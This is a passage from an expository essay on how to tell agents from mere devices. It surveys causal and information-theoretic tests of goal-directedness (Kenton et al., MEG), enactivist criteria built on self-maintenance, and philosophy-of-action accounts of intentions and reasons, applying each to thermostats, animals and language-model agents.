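Including every possible program among the device hypotheses also limits how strongly the method can favour an agent. One such program contains a planner and a goal, so it is a complete mechanical description of an agent. The agent hypothesis's advantage is therefore limited by the length of the code needed to specify the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this effect but makes the result depend on how much computation we think a description should be allowed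 to use.

### Changing what the actions do

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as anything trying to stop the water could. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, and that the method also struggles when a system has only one or two possible actions, because there is too little behaviour to compress. It proposes asking what the system would do if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

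Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the intended square only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right, and 0.3 if it heads left.

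Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse goes where it intended only 25 per cent of the time. The two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should now set off to the left, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right would keep doing so. If the mouse sets off to the left once it has had time to learn about the ice, it was choosing its direction because of where that direction led.

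The experiment can also separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these comparisons into an algorithm that identifies the decisions and goals in a causal model. They prove that the algorithm is correct under assumptions including that agents respond optimally to each change and that the experimenter can make all the required changes.

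The thermostat fails both this test and Miehling and colleagues' criterion because it would not adapt if its switch began to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning, because the training process would have produced different behaviour in a different world, although the finished program generally won't adapt.

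This is plausible for a game-playing program with fixed settings. It is less clear for a language-model agent. Its settings are also fixed, but it can read a message saying that the "save" button now deletes the file. If it then avoids the button, it has adapted without retraining, which seems to meet Kenton and colleagues' definition. They allow people to learn about such changes through language, so it would be odd not to allow the same for a program.

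The test can be hard to carry out. We can change the ice under a mouse many times, but we can't rerun an economy to see how a company would have behaved with different customers. The test also requires us to distinguish ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who helped develop the test, later worked on a paper that criticises this requirement. We can write essentially the same causal model with or without the mechanism variables, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

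### Goal-directedness as a quantity

The later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG applies Dennett's test by measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it is pursuing a given goal than if we assume it chooses at random.

The calculation begins with a utility function *U*, which assigns a value to each outcome. A system might pursue *U* well or badly, so for each level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues construct a model that achieves that level on average and is otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, which explains the name.) The score comes from whichever of these models best predicts the system:

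$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here *π* is the system's actual policy, which gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation, and Π<sub>*U*</sub> is the set of models. *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is what the system can observe when making it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. 𝔼 is an average over the system's actual behaviour. The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts each choice, and the second, which is subtracted, is the score a random guess would get.

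A mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes to it 90 per cent of the time. The best model of the mouse also goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time, so the average log probability it gives the mouse's choices is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. A random guess between the two sides gives ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that goes to it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

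We can read the score as the amount of evidence for goal pursuit over chance. Ten choices by the 90 per cent mouse would typically provide about 3.7 nats, or odds of roughly 40 to 1. The score doesn't change if we measure utility on a different scale, and it is always zero for a goal that the system cannot affect. It is also the same for pursuit and avoidance, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because neither mouse is likely to be behaving that way by accident, but they say one could add a minus sign for avoidance.

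They tested the measure in a small simulated world where a program must walk along a cliff to a goal while the wind pushes it towards the edge. When the program followed its best policy, it scored 37.8 if the goal was a single square and 16.8 if the goal covered three squares. A larger goal is easier to reach by chance, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was pursuing it. In another experiment, a program that took a random step a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. This surprisingly large drop is probably because the models assume that a system makes fewer mistakes where mistakes have worse consequences, whereas this program was just as likely to take a random step at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else.

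If we don't know the goal, we can search through a set of utility functions and use the one that gives the highest score. In the cliff world, this kept the score between about 32 and 35 however large the goal was. The program always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had been given. The inferred goal is useful for predicting the program while those squares are open, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the program would do if they were blocked.

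MEG also makes it hard to separate ends from means. In many cases, a system that pursues an outcome next week must score at least as high for whatever has to happen tomorrow to bring that outcome about. MacDermott and colleagues prove a result of this kind and see it as an advantage, because we can find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the outcome. But the score alone doesn't show which of the two the system pursues for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues' test can show this, because it involves breaking the connection between them and checking whether the behaviour changes.

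### The frame of reference

All of these methods require someone to make choices before the calculation starts. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable and that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They start from a widely used definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a choice.

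The system's boundary is the clearest example. When a person uses a stick, the stick may count as part of the system or as a separate object, depending on what she is doing. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their algorithm's results depend on which variables are in the model. For example, some learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how good those actions are. The algorithm finds two agents if the model includes both parts, and one if the model leaves out these details.

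We have to choose which goals to attribute to a system, because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. We can even suppose that a system values every outcome at zero, and no behaviour could count against this description because every action would be equally good. We therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on which changes in its behaviour we count, as it did for Menace.

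Much of this is convincing, and it is close to Floridi's point about levels of abstraction. But Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary. Their evidence is that many or nearly all systems have more than one plausible description, which shows only that some verdicts change with the frame. Every frame that anyone has a reason to use may still count an adult human as an agent and a stone as a non-agent. The argument is philosophical, and they say that they have not given a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

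They also say that it is unclear how to choose between frames, and suggest predictive power as one possible criterion, which would be a return to Dennett. That would settle many cases, but Jones and Brown could still choose different frames and both predict well. Once two observers agree on a frame, however, the result no longer depends on who is observing. Anyone who accepts the eight posts, the mechanical rule and their weights has to accept odds of 4.7 to 1.

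### Unlisted goals and simple optimisers

The most obvious kind of error occurs when a system has a goal that nobody has thought of. If the robot on the grid is really mapping the floor for cracks, none of the eight posts will predict its moves well, and it may look random. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal. Their example is a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in a way we can't specify.

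Adding goals to the list creates other problems. If the observer considers 800 posts instead of eight, each has a weight of 1/800, and the mechanical rule now beats the red post by about 21 to 1. MEG has no such penalty, so a longer list can raise the score but never lower it. If the list is flexible enough and the "outcomes" include the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score, because its goal can be defined as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

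When users ask the expense-filing agent to file some claims and cancel others, it looks goal-directed only if we measure whether each result matches the instruction. The more obvious measure, whether a claim gets filed, may be misleading because the agent will not seem to be aiming at filed claims in general.

The scores are also a poor measure of how sophisticated a system is. Suppose a thermostat chooses 200 times between heating and not heating, and only one choice each time will keep the room comfortable. If it always chooses correctly, its MEG is 200 × ln 2, or about 139 nats. A chess player who makes 40 moves with about 30 options each can score at most 40 × ln 30, or about 136 nats. Dividing each score by its maximum would not solve the problem, because a perfect thermostat and a perfect chess player would then get the same score.

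MacDermott and colleagues can accept this because they present goal-directedness as only one important aspect of agency. Someone who uses the score to rank agents would find it harder to accept, because a child who starts three projects and finishes none might well score lower than a thermostat.

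## Criteria drawn from living things

Some philosophers and biologists think that an agent differs from a device because something is at stake for the agent itself. A bacterium dies if it can't find food, but a thermostat that lets a room freeze is no worse off, even though the people in the room suffer. They think that tests of function or behaviour leave this difference out. Many who hold this view are enactivists, who think that cognition grows out of a body's activity in its surroundings and is not a computation on internal representations.

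The definition that Abel and colleagues used comes from this tradition. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde collected definitions from robotics, AI and biology, and found that most rely on words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. The definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. Barandiaran and colleagues turn this idea into three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

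### Where the system ends

We can call almost any collection of things a system. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace", but only because someone finds it useful to group them. A clock is more unified because its parts are joined, but to say what belongs to it as a clock, we have to know that it is for telling the time, which is a purpose we gave it. Barandiaran and colleagues think the robots people call agents are usually unified only in these ways.

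Some theorists argue that an agent can't depend on an observer for its boundary. The observer would have to be an agent too, so she would need a second observer to define her boundary, the second would need a third, and so on. To stop the regress, some systems must distinguish themselves from their surroundings. Organisms do this by continually rebuilding themselves, including their outer surface. The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished organisms, whose identity is their own, from artefacts, which get theirs from outside.

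The regress shows that at least one agent must have a boundary that no observer drew, but not that every agent must, since that one agent could draw boundaries around any number of robots. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that a robot whose boundary an observer drew is an agent only in a derivative sense, but they would need a further argument for that.

### What makes an action the system's own

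The second condition is that the agent is the source of what it does. One way to understand this is that the agent supplies the energy. A cell that pumps ions out through its membrane uses its own energy, while a cell drifting in a pond is carried by the water. But a gliding bird flies where it wants to go with only small movements of its wings, even though it gets nearly all its energy from the wind.

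Another suggestion is to test for statistical influence by checking whether changes in the system precede and predict changes in its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues reply with the example of two people going over a cliff, one diving into the sea and the other falling. Only the diver acts, even though gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, which differ physically for only a split second.

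They conclude that an agent need not cause the whole interaction, as long as it sometimes changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E)\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E)\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because the change in each state depends on both states. *Q* stands for all the conditions that govern the interaction, and *p* for those that the agent can alter. In the third equation, the agent's own state changes *p* during some period *T*. When the diver pushes off, she removes the support of the ground, and gravity pulls her down. The same push a few metres from the edge would only make her hop. The bird tilts its wings to change how the wind acts on it.

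Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeler often has to choose what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues' test has a similar problem with its "mechanism" variables.

### Success for whom?

The third condition is that the agent regulates its activity by norms that it can meet or fail to meet. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body and change how her hand meets a cup, but they are not actions, because no goal or norm of hers guides them. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, writes that in agents norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, but if someone tips the bowl and the marble rolls out, the marble hasn't failed at anything.

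The norms also have to be the system's own. A robot that loses a football match has failed by the standards of the people who built it or organised the match, but when a cell absorbs a poison that dissolves its membrane, something has gone wrong for the cell, whatever an observer might prefer. Barandiaran and colleagues infer that a program does not model agency if it only optimises a function fixed from outside.

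On this account, an agent must meet all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother meets two of them, because it is a distinct individual and the warmth keeps its temperature within the range it needs. It fails the third because its mother regulates the exchange, so the kitten is not acting.

### The protocell and the definition

Their main example is a protocell, a very simple cell-like system that researchers simulate or try to make in the laboratory. A network of chemical reactions inside the protocell produces the materials for its boundary, a membrane that keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The membrane decays if the reactions stop, and the chemicals disperse if the membrane breaks.

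The protocell also has norms, because some substances feed its reactions while others destroy its membrane. It becomes a source of activity when it regulates its exchanges with the outside, for example by pumping out ions when their concentration inside could disrupt the reactions. It may benefit just as much from sugar that seeps in through the membrane, but the seeping is not its own activity.

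The final definition first requires an agent to be autonomous, in a much more demanding sense than Floridi and Sanders's. The agent must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to die out if cut off from the rest. The network must also need conditions that depend on its environment. Second, the agent must alter its interaction with the environment in a way that helps keep some of those processes going. A system is an agent only with respect to a particular interaction, so a cell can be an agent when it swims but not when sugar seeps into it.

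The second part matters because some lifeless things also sustain themselves. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, asks what distinguishes flames and hurricanes from a bacterium, and reports the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee's answer that a system acts only if it can select between alternatives. The 2009 definition would exclude the flame because the flame doesn't adjust how it draws up wax when it begins to go out.

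Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate their definition with a bacterium swimming towards sugar, but they specify that its swimming depends on its metabolism. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, report that since the 1960s biologists have mostly studied such swimming as if it were independent of metabolism. In that view, receptors detect a substance and the cell changes direction, whether or not its metabolism can use the substance. The bacterium would then follow a rule fixed by evolution, much as a thermostat follows one fixed by its designer. Egbert and colleagues point to newer evidence that metabolism often does guide bacteria, and they built a simulated protocell that steers in this way. *Defining Agency* leaves open how to classify reflexes that benefit an organism but work independently of the rest of it, so some bacterial behaviour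 remains a borderline case.

### Habits that keep themselves going

The definition mentions processes but not chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues think being alive is sufficient for agency, at least where an organism has to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, but not necessary. Patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices could also form self-sustaining networks.

Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, tested this idea on a simulated robot. The robot's controller links each combination of sensor readings and motor activity to what the motors do next, and every movement strengthens the link that produced it. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* compares this kind of controller to a river basin, where water deepens the channel it follows. A habit tends to disappear if the robot stops performing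 it, so it needs to be performed to last, much as a cell needs to metabolise.

Egbert argues that certain structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals and adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them survive. The candidate for agency is a pattern of movement, and the robot is part of what that pattern needs to continue.

The programmer wrote the rule that makes habits strengthen themselves, but that rule doesn't specify which habits will form, just as the chemical rules governing the protocell don't specify which structures will form. Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, used the same kind of controller and found that several different habits arose spontaneously in each robot. Habits formed through vision resembled one another more than those formed through hearing. These results support the claim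 that self-sustaining patterns can arise without metabolism. The simulation can't settle whether such a pattern has anything at stake, because that is a matter of interpretation.

*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) looks for agents in grids governed by simple local rules, as in the Game of Life, without defining a body or sensors in advance. To count as an agent, a pattern has to form by itself, move, and hold together when disturbed.

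### The thermostat and the company

The thermostat may partly meet the second condition, since it closes a switch that changes how the room heats up. It fails the other two because its sensor and switch do not need the room to be warm in order to last, and it has a target of 20 degrees only because someone turned the dial.

A company is a better candidate. In a bakery, sales pay the wages, the staff make the bread, and the bread brings in the sales. Each of these would soon stop without the others, and the firm can raise its prices or find a cheaper supplier to avoid bankruptcy. A shell company that only owns a building has no such network. Tomczyk argues that groups can meet all three conditions without being alive, but only because their members are alive.

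Some companies pursue goals that have little to do with their own survival. Suppose several investors set up a firm to build one bridge and then dissolve. The firm has to stay solvent while it works, so it has norms of the required kind. But the goal that explains most of its behaviour is finishing the bridge. The investors set that goal, and achieving it will end the firm.

### Barandiaran and Almendros on language models

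Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models completely fail the first and third of the three conditions and partly fail the second. They accept that someone who thinks of the mind as computation will find it hard to deny that the models are agents, since a model can make the same inference as a person who reads that it will rain and concludes that she should take an umbrella.

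People build a language model and keep it running; it does not make or repair itself, and its activity has no direct effect on it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say what would count as the individual. It could be the text passing through the model, the trained network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

They argue that the model also has no norms of its own, because it doesn't have to do anything to keep itself in existence, and it was trained to reduce a measure of error that other people chose. They call its output "purpose-structured" because it learned from texts by people who had purposes. As further evidence, they say that the model never notices a mistake unless prompted, though it can often find the mistake when asked. This evidence is weaker now that language-model agents routinely test their own work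 and try again, but the main argument doesn't depend on it. The expense-filing agent, for example, checks a claim against the user's instructions and the company's policy, and a rejected claim does the agent no harm.

The second condition is less clear-cut. A chat model only responds to prompts, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to something rolling down a slope. But each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so it can reshape the slope as it rolls. Memory, planning and tools increase this ability. Barandiaran and Almendros also compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. The expense-filing agent uses its notes in a similar way, but they help it with only one of the three conditions, because a system can steer itself through a long task without having a stake in the result.

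Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that talks. It can carry out tasks that would count as actions if a person did them.

### Does it matter where goals come from?

A functionalist can accept the biology but deny that it shows what a goal is. Self-maintenance may explain where goals came from, since organisms that did not steer towards food died out. But on the functionalist view, having a goal means having a state that steers behaviour towards some outcome, whether that state came from evolution, training or an engineer. The outcome need not serve self-maintenance either, since a hunger striker has a goal even though pursuing it may kill her.

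Enactivists answer the case of the hunger striker by saying that people sustain more than their bodies. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a "mesh of habits" that sustains itself through her actions, so her work and plans help preserve who she is. If the striker ate, she would protect her body but betray a commitment that is part of her identity.

This answer broadens the criterion. If commitments can make up an identity, a functionalist will ask why a language model's trained character does not count as one. The best reply is probably that the character does not depend on how the model behaves. A chat model with fixed weights can act out of character in one conversation and begin the next unchanged, whereas a person who keeps breaking her promises becomes less trustworthy. But this reply would not exclude a model that kept learning from its own behaviour, if its character could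 fade through disuse.

Enactivists can also reply that the functionalist has mistaken a claim about the present for one about history. A protocell newly made by chemists would have no ancestors, but it would meet the 2009 definition because its organisation already makes some outcomes bad for it. Egbert and Barandiaran argue that if we ignore whether outcomes are good or bad for a system and ask only whether it solves problems, almost anything qualifies as an agent. Even a bottle lid solves the problem of spills, but someone has to decide that spills are a problem, whereas Egbert and Barandiaran think that real agents have problems of their own.

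The bottle lid is an easy case for functionalists, because it has no state that represents spills or specifies that there should be no spills. List and Pettit's table-top robot is harder, because it has a state specifying that the cylinders should stand. A functionalist can therefore say that the robot fails by its own standard if a cylinder falls and stays down. An enactivist will answer that the standard belongs to the designer, since the robot carries on just as well when the cylinders have fallen.

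That difference between the robot and the protocell is a good reason to doubt that anything matters to the robot. It is a weaker reason to deny that the robot acts, because we can describe what it is trying to do, and explain how it failed, without supposing that it has anything to lose. Barandiaran and colleagues leave some room for this conclusion, since they define minimal agency and do not expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word.

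## Cognitive criteria: intentions, reasons and reflection

Enactivists look for agency in what a system has at stake, but most philosophers of action since the 1960s have looked for it in the thinking that leads to behaviour. On their view, the woman who raises her arm to vote acts because of what she wants and believes.

### Reasons as causes

Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Anscombe's test was whether a person could answer the question "Why are you doing that?" from her own point of view. Wong notes in *Interrogating artificial agency* that the person need not have rehearsed the answer, as long as it is available to her. The answer usually includes a goal and a belief about how to reach it. For example, a voter raises her arm because she wants the motion to pass and believes that raising her arm will help.

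In 1963 Davidson argued that a reason must also cause the action. Suppose a man enjoys his rich aunt's company and also hopes to inherit her house. Either would be a reason to visit her, but perhaps he visited only in the hope of inheriting the house. According to Davidson, that hope is the reason he acted on because it caused the visit. He challenged those who deny that reasons are causes to find another way to explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it.

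The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result the standard theory. On this theory, behaviour is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs and desires give the agent a reason for it and cause it in the right way. Unintentional actions depend on intentional ones, as when someone alerts a burglar by turning on the light.

Davidson requires more than List and Pettit do, because the states that represent and motivate must also combine into a reason. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen can use that belief both to answer a guest's question and to decide where to go, whereas a thermostat can use its reading only to close a switch.

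### The climber who lets go

The words "in the right way" are hard to spell out. In Davidson's best-known example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he didn't do anything. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

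A chain can also go wrong later. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him for his money. On the way he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His driving is an action, but he doesn't kill his uncle intentionally. The usual explanation is that the death didn't happen the way he planned. This explanation helps less with the climber, because people don't normally open their hands by doing something else, so there is hardly any plan for the movement to depart from.

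Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop suggest that the climber did not let go on purpose because his movement was not sensitive to his thoughts. If he had been letting go on purpose, a different intention would have produced a different movement, such as opening one hand first or waiting until the other man was above a ledge. His nervousness would have loosened his grip in much the same way whatever the details of his intention.

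The proposal is attractive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* report that there is still no standard solution for cases like the climber's. Davidson doubted that anyone would find one, and came to think that his theory gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for action.

In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) recommends giving up the causal theory because he thinks the examples show that control is what matters. He prefers Harry Frankfurt's idea that we act when our behaviour is under our guidance. A driver coasting downhill without touching the pedals is still guiding the car if he would brake when it went too fast. The climber can't stop his hand from slipping, so he isn't guiding it. However, Di Nucci still has to say what guidance is. If the answer is that the driver's intentions would correct the car's movement, it is close to the sensitivity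 proposal that causal theorists already accept.

### Plans, second thoughts and endorsement

Suppose a woman wants to spend July in Lisbon just as much as she wants to spend it in Oslo, and her beliefs support both trips equally. When she decides on Lisbon, her desires may stay the same, but she acts differently. She looks for flights, turns down a month's work in Oslo, and doesn't reconsider her decision every morning.

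Michael Bratman argues that an intention is a commitment that settles what to do, so that later planning can take the answer for granted, and rules out options that conflict with it. Davidson's early theory treated an intention as a desire and a belief, which leaves out this role. Bratman's account explains how people who can't think about everything at once coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Most philosophers of action now accept that intentions are more than combinations of beliefs and desires.

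The standard theory also misses a difference that interested Frankfurt, between an addict who takes a drug gladly and one who hates his addiction. Both take the drug because they want it and believe it is in the drawer, so the theory explains their actions in the same way. But only the second addict wants to be free of the desire that moves him. Frankfurt called this kind of desire, which is about one's own desires, a second-order desire. He said that a person "identifies" with a desire when she wants it to move her. This lets him explain how someone can act intentionally and still feel overcome by a desire.

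Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the person really wants. Another problem is where second-order desires come from. A woman brought up to believe that her opinions don't matter may sincerely want to be someone who always gives way. Some theorists therefore add the condition that a person's values must not result from oppression (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*).

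On Christine Korsgaard's view, acting for a reason in the full sense means treating something as a reason and endorsing it on reflection. A man who feels an urge to hit someone who has insulted him, for example, can step back and ask whether the insult is really a reason to do so. This capacity explains why we can ask people to justify what they did as well as to explain it. We can explain why a cat stalks a bird by citing its hunger, but we don't expect the cat to justify its behaviour.

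Korsgaard also belongs to a Kantian tradition that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies action from the point of view of someone deciding what to do. If this is the only way to understand agency, a description of a system's internal causes can't establish by itself that the system acts. Critics answer that how anyone controls anything in a world where earlier events explain every movement is what most needs explaining, and that this approach leaves it out.

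David Velleman thinks Frankfurt's addict reveals a flaw in the standard theory. A person can disown any of the desires that move her, so those desires cannot amount to her taking part in the action. Velleman proposed that the one motive she cannot disown is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman instead appeals to policies about which desires to treat as giving reasons. A father may, for example, resolve never to let anger count when he decides how to treat his children. Bratman thinks such policies represent a person's own standpoint because they help to unify her life over time.

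Alfred Mele replies that no desire can be the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide. The unwilling addict does take part in his action, though in a defective way. This seems a good defence of the standard theory, which was meant to explain acting intentionally rather than acting with full self-command. It also means that Bratman, Frankfurt and Korsgaard can each be right about something the theory leaves out without showing that it is wrong about the addict.

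### What the rat has learned

Animals can't explain why they did something, but psychologists can test whether an animal acts because of the outcome it expects, which is one part of acting for a reason. They distinguish goal-directed from habitual control of behaviour. In goal-directed control, an animal represents what an action leads to and how valuable that outcome is, and chooses accordingly. In habitual control, it learns the value of the action itself and repeats what has worked in similar situations, without representing the outcome. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes habits as actions that animals perform without the goal in mind, even if the actions eventually achieve it.

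Computer scientists use a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In a simple version with only one step, the two ways of valuing an action *a* are:

$$Q_{\text{goal}}(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,V(o)\qquad\qquad Q_{\text{habit}}(a)\leftarrow Q_{\text{habit}}(a)+\alpha\,\bigl(r-Q_{\text{habit}}(a)\bigr)$$

*P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action brings about outcome *o*, and *V*(*o*) is the current value of that outcome. On the right, *r* is the reward just received, and *α* sets how much it changes the stored value. Suppose one lever press in ten delivers a food pellet worth 10. With enough practice, both methods give a press a value of about 1. If the pellet then becomes worthless, the first method immediately gives a press a value of 0. The second keeps the value at about 1 and lowers it only after more presses produce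 worthless pellets.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used this kind of difference to find out what rats learn. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The researchers then made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, so that the experimental group learned to avoid the food it had earned and the control group the free food. Afterwards, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

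In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Habit can't explain it either, because pressing brought no food to either group during the test, so any stored value of pressing would have fallen equally in both. Later tests showed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. The rats must therefore have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the food. A sceptic could still suggest that the lever put them off by reminding them of the food, without any expectation of what pressing would do.

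This kind of test can be done without making the animal ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice filled up on a flavoured drink for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training then pressed less if they had drunk the flavour they had earned by pressing than if they had drunk a different one.

According to *Investigating habits*, animals whose training stopped soon after they learned to press a lever for food typically press less when the food loses its value. Animals with long practice are less sensitive to this change. The same lever press can therefore be goal-directed at first and habitual later, though an observer would see no difference until the food lost its value.

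### Can a learning program act for reasons?

The rat's behaviour looks like an action in Davidson's sense, because something like a belief about the lever combines with something like a desire for the food. Patrick Butlin argues that some programs also act for reasons. Model-based reinforcement learners represent the situations their actions will lead to and the values of those situations, and use this information to choose. A program in a maze might turn left because it represents the exit as being on the left and gives the exit a high value. Butlin concludes that such systems "act on the basis of facts which count in favour of their actions" (quoted in Dung, *Understanding Artificial Agency*).

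Butlin does not require this much for agency itself. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, he argues that reinforcement learners count as agents because they learn to exploit how their outputs affect their later inputs, but that supervised learners, which learn from examples of correct answers, do not. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires that an agent be able to model the outcomes of different actions it might take, a condition closer to that of the model-based learner. Both accounts leave room for artificial agents.

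Dung replies that Butlin has shown only goal-directed control. When someone reaches for a cup, her motor system may also calculate the results of possible movements, but she can't reflect on these calculations and is not conscious of them. If any calculation of outcomes were enough for having a reason, these calculations would count as reasons too. For Dung, a reason must be a mental state of the whole system.

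Dung proposes two conditions that he thinks are together sufficient for a system to own its reasons. The first is that the system has beliefs. He borrows Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account, on which a belief is a state that carries information, can combine with different goals and with other information, has some internal structure, and changes in response to new evidence. The maze program would need to use its representation of the exit for more than getting out, for example to avoid the exit when danger lies beyond it. The second condition, which comes from Korsgaard, is that the system can represent its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some simpler way.

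The motor system is a good counterexample to the claim that all calculation of outcomes is acting for a reason, but less clearly one to Butlin's view. The calculations in someone's motor system belong to a part of her, and she has other reasons for wanting the cup. The maze program's calculations direct everything it does, so there may be no larger agent with separate reasons. Dung can answer that this shows only that the program's reasons have no owner. The dispute then depends largely on whether an agent needs a point of view on its own reasons, or whether it is enough for those reasons to guide the whole agent.

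### Attitudes and awareness

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions "propositional attitudes" because each is an attitude towards something that could be true or false, such as the proposition that there is tea in the kitchen. The standard theory explains action in terms of these attitudes. Followers of Dennett can attribute them wherever doing so helps predict behaviour, but most defenders of the standard theory think a system has them only if it contains states that actually represent what the attitudes are about. This can be hard to establish. Kim Sterelny argues that a drive, which need not represent anything, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire would.

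Some philosophers think that much human action doesn't depend on attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. A jazz musician responds to the drummer without consulting any beliefs, and a driver changes gear while thinking about dinner. On this view, skill and the demands of the situation explain what they do. Defenders of the standard theory, which explains actions by these attitudes, reply that it never required conscious deliberation and that learned routines can handle the details. They say the driver is changing gear because she intends to get home.

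This reply is fairly strong, because such skills usually serve longer-term intentions. The claim that no action involves representation is even harder to defend. Someone who saves for retirement is adjusting to a situation that is decades away and may never arrive, so nothing in her present surroundings could be guiding her directly.

Philosophers also dispute whether an agent must be conscious. Davidson described a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste but is not aware of this reason at the time. Davidson held that the cook acts intentionally as long as he would have reasoned that way had he been aware of his attitudes. But few philosophers would accept that we might perform all our actions without being aware of our reasons.

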